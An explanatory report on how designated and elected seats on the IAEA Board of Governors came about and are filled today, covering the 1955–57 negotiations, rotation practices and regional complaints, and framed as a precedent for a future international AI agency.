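# Reserved seats for technologically advanced states on the IAEA Board of Governors, and what they imply for an AI agency

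## What the IAEA Board does and why some of its seats are reserved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It helps states use nuclear science for electricity, medicine, farming and research, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Under his proposal, the nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium and fissionable material (material that can be used in reactors or bombs) to the agency, which would allot it to peaceful projects. The IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. By September 2023 it had 178 member states.

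Two bodies make the Agency's policy. The General Conference includes every member state and meets once a year, with one vote per state. The Board of Governors (the Board) has 35 members, also with one vote each, and usually meets five times a year. The General Conference is formally the higher body, but *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr 2024), written by Finland's nuclear counsellor in Vienna, calls the Board by far the more important in practice. This is largely because 178 states meeting once a year cannot supervise inspectors. The Board can also act between annual conferences, as it did on 3 March 2022, when it passed its first resolution on the danger to Ukrainian nuclear sites after Russia's invasion in February.

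The Board currently has 13 designated seats and 22 elected seats. The outgoing Board gives the designated seats, for one-year terms, to states it judges to be among the most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference fills the elected seats by vote for two-year terms, under regional quotas.

Both routes depend on a map that exists only for composing the Board. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute divides the world into eight areas:

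- North America
- Latin America
- Western Europe
- Eastern Europe
- Africa
- Middle East and South Asia (MESA)
- South East Asia and the Pacific (SEAP)
- Far East

The quotas for elected seats are set by area. This division also limits how concentrated the designated seats can be in a few areas, because an area with no state among the world's most advanced still gets a designated seat for its most advanced member.

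### What a seat is worth

The Board is best known for its work on safeguards, the inspections and material accounting the Agency uses to check that a state keeps its nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons conclude safeguards agreements with the Agency covering all their nuclear material, and the Board approves these agreements. The Board also adopted the model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors considerably stronger methods.

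A Board seat matters most when inspectors report that a state has broken its undertakings. Under Article XII of the Statute, their report goes to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass it to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and demand the return of materials. So the 35 governments on the Board, not the inspectors, decide whether a state has broken its undertakings. They do so by a simple majority of those voting, and their decision may lead to action in the Security Council.

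The Board also appoints the Director General for a four-year term, subject to the General Conference's approval, and has authority and control over the Director General. It approves the Agency's safety standards. It also recommends admitting new members and suspending members that persistently violate the Statute, but the General Conference makes the final decision in both cases.

The budget works in a similar way. Each year the Board submits a budget to the General Conference, which can approve it or send it back with recommendations. If the Conference sends it back, the Board submits another. The Conference cannot write a budget itself. In both bodies, the budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

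Under these voting rules, if all 35 members vote, 18 votes carry an ordinary decision and 12 can block a budget. The 13 designated states could block a budget if they voted together, but they would need five allies to pass an ordinary decision. In practice, members usually look for consensus, a habit diplomats call the "Vienna Spirit", although Fyhr notes that votes have become more common in the last few years. States outside the Board may attend its meetings and speak, but they have no vote and so cannot withhold consent when the others want agreement.

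### The suppliers' draft of 1955

The founders reserved seats because of the kind of agency they thought they were building. Eisenhower had described something like a bank, in which a few states would deposit nuclear material, the Agency would store it, and states that wanted reactors would draw on it. It needed depositors, and in 1954 there were very few. Some states could produce fissionable material and others had source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium, from which nuclear fuel is made), but most had neither.

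The United States began by negotiating with the Soviet Union alone. On 19 March 1954 it gave the Soviet ambassador an outline in which the main contributors would sit on the governing board. The Soviets wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons first. That summer the United States decided to go ahead without them if necessary. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft of October 1956 that has since been declassified, records how it chose its partners. Britain and Canada came first, as the closest atomic allies. France joined next, together with the two chief producers of uranium, Belgium and South Africa. The United States then added Australia and Portugal so that the group would include every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced uranium in quantity, which brought the number of negotiating states to eight, all of which expected to be suppliers.

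According to the US State Department, the eight discussed the composition of the Board more than any other issue. They agreed that a small number of states would supply the Agency for years to come and that ignoring this would be unrealistic. They disagreed over how to allocate seats on that basis, and dropped two simpler schemes before settling on designation.

One scheme was weighted voting, in which a state's voting power would grow with its contributions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank already worked this way, but their members paid in money. An atomic agency would receive ore from one state, enriched uranium from another and engineers from a third, and experts advised the negotiators that valuing such different things would be too difficult technically.

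The other scheme was to name permanent members, as the UN Charter does for the Security Council. The obvious candidates were Canada, France, Britain and the United States. The negotiators worried that other countries would probably build important atomic programmes over the years, making any fixed list out of date, and that a state with a permanent seat might contribute little. All eight negotiating states also wanted to be on the list, and eight was too many, especially if the Soviet Union and India were to join later.

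The draft that the United States circulated on 22 August 1955, to all 84 states that belonged to the United Nations or its specialised agencies, was a compromise. It proposed a Board of 16 in three categories:

- five designated members that contributed most in technical assistance and fissionable material;
- five more designated members from among the principal producers and contributors of source material;
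- six members elected by the General Conference, with due regard to geography, to contributions of other kinds and to states outside the first two categories.

Eight states had written these rules, which created ten designated seats. About forty governments sent comments, many of them unfriendly. Israel said that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. In the UN General Assembly that autumn, the Indonesian delegate warned against repeating the inequalities of the first industrial revolution, which had divided makers of manufactured goods from suppliers of raw materials.

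In its reply of October 1955, the Soviet Union insisted that no country or group of countries should have a privileged position in the Agency, but it also proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council become permanent members of the Board. It asked for a larger Board, and for India, Indonesia, Egypt and Romania to have seats on the first one.

Later that month the United States invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join the eight. It did so partly because the General Assembly had complained that future members had too little say in the draft, and partly, the US State Department acknowledges, to keep the Soviets from calling a meeting of their own. American officials had recognised a year earlier that the original group included no country from Latin America or Asia, but had left it unchanged because eight was already a large number for drafting.

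### The argument of 1956

The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and had the other governments' written comments to work from. Noah Mayhew, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reconstructs their debate from the Agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). By his account, most of the twelve accepted that the leading contributors of assistance and material should have designated seats, and some openly called these seats permanent. They had more trouble with the second category, the seats for producers of source material.

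Belgium, then one of the main producers, argued for them most forcefully. Its delegate said that there would be no Agency without producers, so representation was due to them "as a right accruing to them as producers." This claim that producers deserved representation went further than the American premise, which was that an agency dependent on a few suppliers would be prudent to keep them closely involved. The American argument would no longer apply if the suppliers stopped supplying, whereas Belgium's was based on what a country mined, whether or not any of it went to the Agency.

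Burma and Denmark, which were outside the group and sent written comments, objected to the same category. Burma feared a "monopoly" of the Board by a few countries, and Denmark foresaw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". They could object while accepting that suppliers mattered, because their point was that a supplier can protect its interests by deciding what to supply and on what terms, and hardly needs a guaranteed vote over everyone else's projects as well.

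That reading best fits the complaint India made as a participant in the negotiations. Its delegate said that a few industrially advanced countries would control the technology, and that if they also dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" yet known. India was worried in particular about plutonium. The draft Statute gave the Agency a say over the plutonium that a reactor produces as a by-product, and over what became of it. At the conference later that year, India argued that a Board acting on political or economic grounds might use such powers to deny states the material they needed for their development.

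Egypt, also writing from outside, argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to earn a state a seat on the Board, states claiming that superiority should have to prove it. Nobody took this up. Article XX of the Statute defines "source material" and "special fissionable material" down to the isotopes but does not define "most advanced", so the outgoing Board decides what the term means each time it applies it.

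Many of the twelve also wanted the General Conference to be the higher body and the elected seats to outnumber the designated ones. They got part of this. Under the April 1956 draft, the General Conference would elect ten of the Board's 23 members. This raised the elected share from 38 to 43 per cent, but the designated members kept their majority.

India had more success with geography. It was the first delegation to propose eight named regions, and the group adopted its list almost unchanged, replacing "South America" with "Latin America" and "East Asia" with "Far East". Bertrand Goldschmidt, who later represented France on the Board for more than twenty years, recalled that earlier UN agencies' statutes had not named regions and had used only the phrase "equitable geographical distribution" (quoted in Fyhr).

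The twelve also made a less noticed change that may have mattered more. Under the 1955 draft, a state had to contribute to qualify for a designated seat. The new text dropped that condition and made designation depend only on how advanced the state was in "the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked for the American side in the negotiations, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that the five leading atomic powers were in effect permanent members for as long as they stayed ahead, whether or not they gave the Agency anything.

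The change undercut the original case for reserving seats, which was that suppliers deserved a say because the Agency would depend on what they supplied. Once the test became advancement, a state could qualify by being good at nuclear technology at home. One can still defend the rule by arguing, for instance, that technically capable states are better judges of technical questions, or that an agency without the leading powers would be powerless. But the negotiators had mostly relied on the argument about suppliers.

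### The New York conference

More than eighty states met at the United Nations in New York from 20 September to 26 October 1956 to settle the final text. Delegates almost immediately raised the lack of a link between seats and contributions. Denmark and Iran proposed that the Board take contributions into account when it designated members. The Danish delegate said that surely nobody would want a state to sit as an advanced country if it was unwilling to give. The Philippine delegate wondered what use a producer was to the Agency unless it contributed. South Africa's delegate asked how anyone would value the contributions, or even decide which transactions counted, an objection that had already defeated weighted voting. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment.

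The South African objection is fair, but it proves less than it seems to, because comparing how advanced two nuclear programmes are is no easier than comparing the value of their contributions. It is arguably harder, since a contribution at least has a quantity and a date. The drafters left the problem of measurement to the Board, which could settle it in private by agreeing on names.

The Philippines proposed that the General Conference fill the three seats that the twelve had reserved for producers of source material and suppliers of technical assistance. This would have changed the Board from 13 designated and 10 elected seats to 10 designated and 13 elected, giving elected members a majority. The Philippine delegation did not press for a vote, saying that it wished to cooperate with any project that might bring the Agency into existence. Two other amendments, which sought more seats for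 Africa and the Middle East, went to a vote and failed.

None of the amendments on the Board's composition passed, partly because the twelve, including the Americans and Soviets, had agreed a text among themselves and defended it together. The US delegate, James Wadsworth, called it a finely balanced compromise in which "even one small part cannot be changed without affecting the whole." India accepted the text despite its complaints about colonialism. Its delegate, Homi Bhabha, told the conference that India could not expect others to give way on the articles it disliked without reopening the articles they disliked. India also stood to receive the designated seat for South Asia. The conference's main committee approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

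The critics had more success in changing the powers of the Board and the General Conference. The 1955 draft had given the Board "complete authority" to carry out the Agency's functions and determine its policies, and the twelve had already removed the reference to policy. At the New York conference, Indonesia and Pakistan won the General Conference the right to discuss any matter within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations on it, by 76 votes to none, and the right to approve the Director General's appointment, by 77 to 1. A Polish proposal that the General Conference should determine the Agency's general policy lost by 37 votes to 24. Bechhoefer and Stein estimate that the New York conference adopted about half of all the amendments that came to a vote. It adopted none on the Board's seats, which suggests that the suppliers cared much more about who sat on the Board than about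 what the General Conference could discuss.

They did offer two consolations. The first was that the question of a general review of the Statute would go on the agenda of the fifth General Conference, and delegates understood that the review would include the Board. By then, several more states were likely to be producing uranium or thorium on a large scale, and the existing producers' privilege would look harder to justify. The second concerned the body that would prepare for the Agency's opening.

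### The formula of 1957 and the first Board

When Article VI came into force in 1957, it gave Board seats to three groups. The first group was the five members most advanced in nuclear technology in the world, plus the most advanced member in each area that had none of the five. The second was made up of two producers of source material, chosen only from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one supplier of technical assistance. The third was ten elected members.

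| How the seat was filled | First holders, 1957 | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Designated: the five most advanced members | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 5 |
| Designated: the most advanced member in each remaining area | Brazil (Latin America), South Africa (Africa and the Middle East), India (South Asia), Australia (South East Asia and the Pacific), Japan (Far East) | 5 |
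| Designated: producers of source material | Czechoslovakia, Portugal | 2 |
| Designated: supplier of technical assistance | Sweden | 1 |
| Elected: one from each of seven areas | Argentina, Italy, Romania, Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia, Korea | 7 |
| Elected: no fixed area | Guatemala, Peru, Turkey | 3 |
| **Total** | | **23** |

The areas were not quite today's. Africa shared one with the Middle East, and South Asia had one to itself.

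The total of 23 was a result of the formula and did not appear in it. Suppose that the five leading states lie in *k* different areas. The number of areas left over is then 8 − *k*, and the size of the Board is

5 + (8 − *k*) + 3 + 10 = 26 − *k*.

In 1957 the five states were in North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, so *k* was 3 and the Board had 23 members. If Japan had overtaken France, *k* would have risen to 4 and the Board would have shrunk to 22. A change in the technical ranking could change how many seats there were as well as who held them.

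The producers' category was the weakest of the three. A state that held one of its seats could not receive a seat in the same category the next year, so the four producers on the list could only take turns, two at a time. Belgium, which had claimed a seat by right, could sit as a producer every other year at most. This rule did not apply to the top five. On 23 June 1959, the Board again designated Canada, France, Britain and the Soviet Union, along with Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1959). The producers' category has since disappeared from the Statute, but under Article VI, advancement in nuclear technology still includes "the production of source materials", which favours a country with uranium mines over an equally capable one without them.

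The outgoing Board designates some members of the incoming one, but in 1957 there was no outgoing Board. The drafters therefore used an annex to the Statute to set up a Preparatory Commission, which was to make the first designations, prepare the first General Conference, and study the Agency's finances and programme. The annex did not require ratification and took effect on 26 October 1956, the day the Statute opened for signature. The General Conference elected the other ten members in October 1957, five of them for one year, so that in later years half of the elected seats would fall vacant at a time.

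The Commission had 18 members. Twelve, named in the annex, were the states that had negotiated the draft. The New York conference chose the other six: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru. All six were from Asia, Africa or Latin America, which was the second consolation to the critics.

Of the 13 states that the Commission designated, all but Sweden were its own members. Five more members, all from the developing regions, then won elected seats, so 17 of the Commission's 18 states sat on the first Board. Only Belgium was left out. The choices may still have been right on the merits, since nobody in 1957 could have left the United States or the Soviet Union off a list of advanced nuclear states. But the outcome shows that a body that designates its own successor tends to reappoint its own members, and that whoever makes the first selection has a long influence over later ones.

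The bargain also rested on a poor forecast. Seats were reserved in exchange for supplies that a few states would deposit with the Agency. By the time the Agency opened, hardly any such deposits were expected, but the seats remained reserved. Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the Agency in 1953, and that in 1957 none of them looked likely to happen soon. The most important was to reduce the American and Soviet stocks of weapons material.

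Proposals for an international AI agency draw on this model because such an agency would depend on much the same bargain. A few states hold most of the technology, and the agency would have little to verify if they refused to join.

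## Filling the Board each year

Every September, terms end for 24 of the Board's 35 seats: all 13 designated seats, which have one-year terms, and half of the 22 elected seats, which have two-year terms. Most of the designated seats go straight back to the states that held them, partly because of the rules in Article VI and partly out of habit.

### The rules in force

The outgoing Board first names the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member in each area that has none of those ten. All 35 Board members may vote on these designations, including the 11 whose elected terms are about to end and the 13 designated members whose own seats are being decided.

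Article VI of the IAEA Statute requires the Board to designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference. The 2026 Conference ran from 14 to 18 September, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), so the Board had until 16 July. The Conference voted on the elected seats on 17 September. Both designated and elected members take their seats when the Conference closes. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026), a Russian news report on the vote, reported that the new Board would choose its officers on 21 September.

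Because the Board designates members before the Conference elects the rest, a state that the Board passes over in the summer still has two months to seek an elected seat. The Conference also knows who the designated members are before it votes. Without knowing this, it could hardly have regard to equitable representation "on the Board as a whole", as Article VI requires. But the same article fixes a quota for each area, so the Conference has little room to correct an imbalance among the designated seats.

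The quotas cover 20 of the 22 elected seats. Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa have four each, Eastern Europe has three, MESA has two, and SEAP and the Far East have one each. North America has none, because its two members, Canada and the United States, both hold designated seats.

The other two are floating seats, each of which passes among three areas. One is open to MESA, SEAP and the Far East, and the other to Africa, MESA and SEAP. If the three areas sharing a seat take strict turns, each holds it for two years in every six. Delegates count these seats in thirds. A table that Morocco submitted in 1995 gives Africa 4⅓ elected seats, MESA 2⅔, SEAP 1⅔ and the Far East 1⅓.

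An elected member cannot run again for the next term, whereas the Board may redesignate a designated member indefinitely. In 1977 five African and Asian states proposed dropping the bar on re-election, but the United States and Canada opposed the change. Mayhew recounts that the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries, replied that no other international organisation had such a rule and that the rule treated elected members worse than designated ones.

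The bar can keep a state off the Board for as little as one year. Half of the elected seats come up each year, so a state that leaves one September can run for a different seat the next. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Eleven countries newly elected to IAEA board* (2021) lists Colombia and Pakistan among the winners, and the IAEA (2024) announced that both had won seats again three years later, after a single year off the Board.

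### Where the number thirteen comes from

Article VI does not contain the number thirteen. As under the 1957 formula, the total depends on *k*, the number of areas in which the most advanced states lie, but there are now ten of those states instead of five. The number of designated seats is therefore

10 + (8 − *k*) = 18 − *k*,

and with the 22 elected members the Board has 40 − *k*. At present *k* is 5, which gives 13 designated seats and a Board of 35.

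| Areas containing the ten most advanced states | Areas left over | Designated seats | Size of the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 37 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 36 |
| **5** | **3** | **13** | **35** |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| 7 | 1 | 11 | 33 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 32 |

So the Board grows when advanced states cluster in a few areas and shrinks when they are spread out.

In 1995, Western Europe had four of the 13 designated seats, North America and the Far East had two each, and the other five areas had one each. These figures come from the Moroccan table in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), a report on a year of talks among member states about changing the Board.

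This division reveals most of the ten. An area gets a seat for its most advanced member only if it contains none of the ten, so if an area has two or more designated seats, all the states holding them must be among the ten. That accounts for eight states: two in North America, four in Western Europe and two in the Far East. The remaining two must come from the five areas with a single seat. Russia, in Eastern Europe, is surely one. The other could be India, Australia, South Africa, or whichever of Argentina and Brazil holds the Latin American seat. The Board does not need to decide which, because each of these states would hold a seat anyway as the most advanced in its area.

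A newcomer to the ten could change the size of the Board, depending on which state it replaced. Suppose the Board decided that South Korea belonged among the ten. If South Korea replaced a Western European state, that state would lose its seat, the ten would still lie in five areas, and the number of designated seats would stay at 13. If it replaced India instead (assuming India is the tenth), the ten would lie in only four areas. India would then keep a seat as the most advanced member in the Middle East and South Asia, and the Board would grow from 35 members to 36. No state would lose its seat, and no one would have to amend the Statute.

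The Board has had 35 members since China took a designated seat in 1984. If the Board had redone its ranking of technologically advanced states every year, the total would probably have changed at least once in those four decades.

### How the Board designates

The Board has not published a ranking since 1957. Its memorandum to the first General Conference separated the five most advanced states in the world from those that were the most advanced only in their areas. According to Mayhew, it never made that distinction again. The 1963 list named ten states in alphabetical order, from Argentina to the United States, and did not show on which ground each one qualified.

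In June 1994 the Board asked for a closer look at how it was applying the rules on designation, in time for the next year's consultations. The group assigned to this received proposed criteria from the Philippines and from Belgium but could not agree on any of them. According to the IAEA report, the group concluded that "designating members to the Board in alphabetical order" was satisfactory for the time being. This must mean that the Board approves a single unranked list, since nobody chooses states by their initial letter.

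An unranked list lets members avoid an annual dispute over which states are more advanced. It also makes the decision hard to challenge, because a state that believes it has overtaken a designated member has no ranking or stated reasons to contest.

Mostly the same states have held the designated seats year after year. As early as 1969 the United States described these seats as "11 de facto permanent members". All ten states on the 1963 list appear to hold designated seats in 2026–27, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. None of the three states that sat in 1963 as producers of uranium or suppliers of assistance has a designated seat today. China, Germany and one rotating Western European state have gained designated seats since 1963.

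The proposals of 1995 show how firmly delegates took the incumbents for granted. Five delegations wanted seats for South Korea and Ukraine, both of which had substantial nuclear industries. They proposed increasing the ten seats to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would fill the new ones, and did not suggest that the Board compare the two states with the existing ten. Under the wording of Article VI, the Board could have designated either state that summer if it had been willing to find it more advanced than one of the ten.

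### Seats that states share

Argentina and Brazil share the designated seat for Latin America. In 1957 Brazil had it and Argentina held an elected seat. By 1963 they had changed places, and by 1973 they had changed back.

Argentina and Brazil still alternate between Latin America's designated seat and an elected one, seemingly every two years, the length of an elected term. The General Conference elected Argentina in September 2024 for a term ending in September 2026. Brazil sat on the Board in 2025–26 without having won an election in 2024 or 2025, so it must have held the designated seat. In September 2026 the Conference elected Brazil until 2028. Argentina could not run again, and the designated seat needed a holder other than Brazil, so the Board has almost certainly designated Argentina. Both countries were also on the Board in 2021–22, although neither had won a seat in 2021, which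 suggests that one was elected in 2020 while the other was the designated member.

The arrangement lets both countries sit on the Board continuously, which neither could do through elections alone because of the bar on consecutive terms. The Statute does not provide for this arrangement. It depends on the Board designating the right country at the right time, and on the Latin American group keeping one of its five elected seats free for the other. In effect, the area has two permanent members, which leaves four seats for its other countries.

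In Western Europe, by contrast, France, Germany and the United Kingdom keep three of the area's four designated seats, and the fourth changes hands. Italy held it in 1973. Belgium sat on the Board in 2024–25 and then won an elected seat in September 2025, which it could not have done from another elected seat, so its previous seat must have been designated. The Netherlands was on the Board in 2025–26 without having won either of the last two elections, so it had taken over Belgium's designated seat. Italy held one of the area's elected seats from 2024 to 2026. A Western European state that gives up the shared designated seat can move to an elected one, as Belgium did without a break.

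This rotation is harder to reconcile with the Statute than the Latin American one. Argentina and Brazil alternate as the most advanced state in their area, and their programmes may be close enough that either designation is reasonable. But Western Europe's four designated members must all be among the ten most advanced states in the world. Belgium was designated in 2024–25 but not the following year, when the Netherlands was. Taken literally, this means that Belgium dropped out of the top ten within a year and the Netherlands entered it.

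There is a reasonable case for taking turns when candidates are about equally advanced. In 1977 Goldschmidt, then France's representative on the Board, and two others drew up criteria for designation. A second group of three extended them in 1989 and took in suggestions from "countries competing for designation". Belgium supplied the 1989 scheme to the 1995 talks. The paper does not name the area in which the countries were competing, though Western Europe, with several middle-sized nuclear programmes, is the most likely. The guidelines told users to treat countries with similar total marks as equal. If several states tie for tenth place, the Board has to choose among them, and taking turns is at least fair to those waiting.

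### How South Africa lost its seat

The Board has taken a designated seat away from a long-standing holder at least once. South Africa had held the seat for its area since 1957, but in 1977 the Board voted to designate Egypt instead because of apartheid.

The vote needed only a simple majority. The Board had 34 members at the time, so 18 votes would have carried the decision even if everyone took part, and the elected members alone had 22. The elected members have power over the designated ones because they outnumber them and vote each year on whether to keep them on the Board.

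The legal objection is that Article VI lets the Board consider only how advanced a state is, and does not mention a government's conduct at home. On this wording, the Board could replace South Africa with Egypt only if Egypt had become more advanced. The wording also favoured South Africa because it counts the production of source material, and South Africa was one of the world's chief producers of uranium. The Statute does allow the General Conference to suspend a member for persistent violations, but this takes a two-thirds majority. Not redesignating a state achieves part of the same result with half the votes and without any finding of a violation.

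Supporters of the change could answer that the Statute does not define "most advanced" and leaves that judgment to the Board. They could also argue that a state the rest of Africa refused to accept could not represent Africa on the Board. That is a reasonable political argument, but the Statute does not require a designated member to represent anybody, only to be the most advanced member in its area.

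South Africa returned after apartheid ended. At the 1996 General Conference, Morocco's ambassador said that the African group had excluded South Africa throughout apartheid and then welcomed it back, and he offered this as an example for Israel to follow. His account is slightly oversimplified, because South Africa held Africa's designated seat for twenty of those years. The country appears to hold that seat again today.

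A designated seat is therefore less secure than a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which the other members cannot remove by a vote. But the case is unusual. Russia was still on the Board in September 2026, more than four years after it invaded Ukraine, according to Kommersant.

### The Board of 2026–27

The Agency announces the elected members by name, so that part of the Board's membership is clear. The eleven states whose terms run until 2027 appear in a notice by the IAEA (2025) and are listed in full in Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025). Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese report of the Agency's announcement, lists the eleven whose terms run until 2028.

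The designated members in the table below are inferred. For 2025–26, removing the elected states from Energy News Africa's list of the Board leaves nine: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Netherlands. If the seats are divided by area as they were in 1995, North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Africa each have one of the four missing seats, customarily held by the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and South Africa respectively. For 2026–27, the only change the election results require is that Argentina replace Brazil.

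The Netherlands' membership is the least certain, because its seat rotates. Kommersant lists it as a member, but did so before the new Board had met and may have been describing the old one. The areas are also inferred from the quotas and the area each state has usually sat in, because the Agency has never adopted an official list.

| Area | Designated (inferred) | Elected until 2027 | Elected until 2028 | Seats |
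|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none | none | 2 |
| Latin America | Argentina | Chile, Peru | Brazil, Honduras, Mexico | 6 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Portugal | Greece, Sweden | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania | Slovakia | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | Niger, Togo | Angola, Nigeria | 5 |
| MESA | India | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | 4 |
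| SEAP | Australia | none | Malaysia, New Zealand | 3 |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | none | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **11** | **11** | **35** |

Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa and the Far East each have exactly as many elected members as their quotas require. MESA and SEAP each have one more than their quota, so they must hold the two floating seats.

A year earlier, Africa held one of these floating seats, with five elected members in 2025–26 (Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger and Togo) against a quota of four. In September 2026 the terms of Egypt, Ghana and Morocco ended, and only Angola and Nigeria replaced them. SEAP lost Thailand and gained Malaysia and New Zealand. The simplest explanation is that the floating seat passed from Africa to SEAP. allAfrica reports that Angola's embassy in Vienna said the country was joining a group of six seats reserved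 for Africa. The previous Board had six African members, counting South Africa, but the new one seems to have only five.

### Whose turn it is

Article VI sets the number of elected seats for each area but not how to choose the states that fill them. The member states in each area form a group that decides whose turn it is, and each group has its own procedure. When a group puts forward exactly as many candidates as it has seats, the General Conference has no contest to decide. There was a contest at the first Conference, in 1957, when Morocco stood for a seat with no fixed area and lost. One can still arise if a state refuses to wait for its group's approval, as Kazakhstan did in 2025.

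How long a state waits depends mainly on how many others share its area's seats. If *n* states take equal turns at *s* seats, each of them sits for two years in every 2*n*/*s*, and so spends

2*n*/*s* − 2

years off the Board between terms. In 1977 the Agency had 25 African members. Leaving out South Africa, which had the designated seat, 24 states shared four elected seats and a third of a floating one, which gives a wait of about nine years. The result for MESA, with 16 members including India, is also about nine. These figures agree with what Pakistan told the Board that year: the average interval was over nine years in Africa and MESA and under six in the other areas.

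Sharing designated seats also affects this wait. Latin America had 20 members in 1995. If one of them had kept the designated seat and the other 19 had taken equal turns at the five elected seats, each would have waited about five and a half years. Because Argentina and Brazil occupy one of the five elected seats between them, the other 18 states share four, and the wait rises to seven years.

Colombia and Pakistan were each back on the Board within a year, which suggests that few groups take strictly equal turns. In the 1995 talks, some delegations asked for elections within each area to be "not only equitable but also rotational", which implies that they had not always been.

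Romania's record shows how long a state can wait for a seat. It served nine terms between the Agency's founding and 2010, according to Marica (2025) in *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*. That was roughly one every six years, but it then waited 15 years for its tenth. Romania has more rivals than during the Cold War, because the break-up of the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia brought new states into its area. By 1995 Eastern Europe had 17 Agency members, according to a table in the IAEA report. Lithuania and Slovakia, which hold the area's other two elected seats in 2026–27, both joined after the Cold War.

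## Complaints from African and Middle Eastern states and from states without an area

Governments that object to the Board's composition have three complaints. African and Middle Eastern states say their areas have too few seats. Iran says the states with designated seats never have to give them up. A dozen members cannot win an elected seat because no area group has admitted them. A remedy for one complaint may not address another. Extra seats for Africa, for instance, would not help a state that belongs to no area.

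### Too few seats for Africa and the Middle East

The first complaint predates the Agency. The draft Statute that went to the 1956 New York conference put Africa and the Middle East in a single area with one guaranteed elected seat. Few African countries were independent then. Liberia proposed splitting the area in two, with a seat for each part. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed keeping the area whole and guaranteeing it two seats. Before the vote on the second proposal, Mexico's delegate warned that if it passed, Latin America would put forward a proposal of its own. Both proposals failed, the second on a tied vote, according to a later South African account.

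African states might still have gained a second seat through an informal agreement. Three of the ten elected seats were not assigned to any area. In February 1961 South Africa told the Board that the twelve states that drafted the Statute had reached a "gentleman's agreement" to give two of these seats to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. Nobody had written it down, and the South African delegate conceded that not every government was committed to it. Mayhew found that some members insisted that the agreement existed and others did not.

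At the first election, in October 1957, Guatemala and Peru won two of the three seats, as the agreement reportedly provided. Turkey won the third, and Morocco, the second candidate from Africa and the Middle East, lost. This does not prove that anyone broke a promise, because the twelve could at most commit their own votes and the Agency already had about sixty members. But South Africa dated the mistrust among states in the area from that election.

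In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that guaranteed the area three elected seats, but at the same session it again elected no African country. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, Britain proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work with every right except the vote. A few Board members called this "second-class membership", but none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia expressed interest in February 1962 and took up their places that September, after the Conference had again elected no African state. For the following year, apartheid South Africa, which held the area's designated seat, was the only African state with a vote on the Board.

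The amendment took effect in 1963, and another in 1973 made Africa an area of its own with four elected seats. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for three more elected seats for Africa and two more for the Middle East and South Asia (MESA), which would have enlarged the Board from 34 members to 39. Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members (23 per cent) but only 15 per cent of the seats. MESA had 16 members (just under 15 per cent) and 10 per cent of the seats.

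The request would have given Africa and MESA close to strictly proportional representation. If designated seats are included and a share in a floating seat counts as a third of a seat, Africa would have had 8⅓ of 39 seats (21 per cent) and MESA 5⅔ (14.5 per cent). Both would still have been slightly below their share of the membership.

The United States answered that a state's advancement in nuclear technology and its financial support for the Agency should count as well as geography. Bangladesh's delegate retorted that this was "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution", based on how much technical knowledge a state had.

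The wording of Article VI supports Bangladesh's position. Its rule for elected seats requires the General Conference to have regard to the equitable representation of the members in each area, and doesn't mention money or technology. Advanced states already receive designated seats for being advanced, so weighing advancement when dividing up the elected seats would count it twice.

Niger argued instead that Africa and MESA included the principal producers of uranium, and that it would be absurd if they could not make themselves heard on the Board. This is closer to an argument on American terms than to the flat rejection of the American premise that Mayhew sees in it. If contributions earn seats, uranium is a contribution, as Belgium had insisted in 1956 when it was a leading producer itself. By 1983 the United States had stopped mentioning finance, though it still wanted technology taken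 into account.

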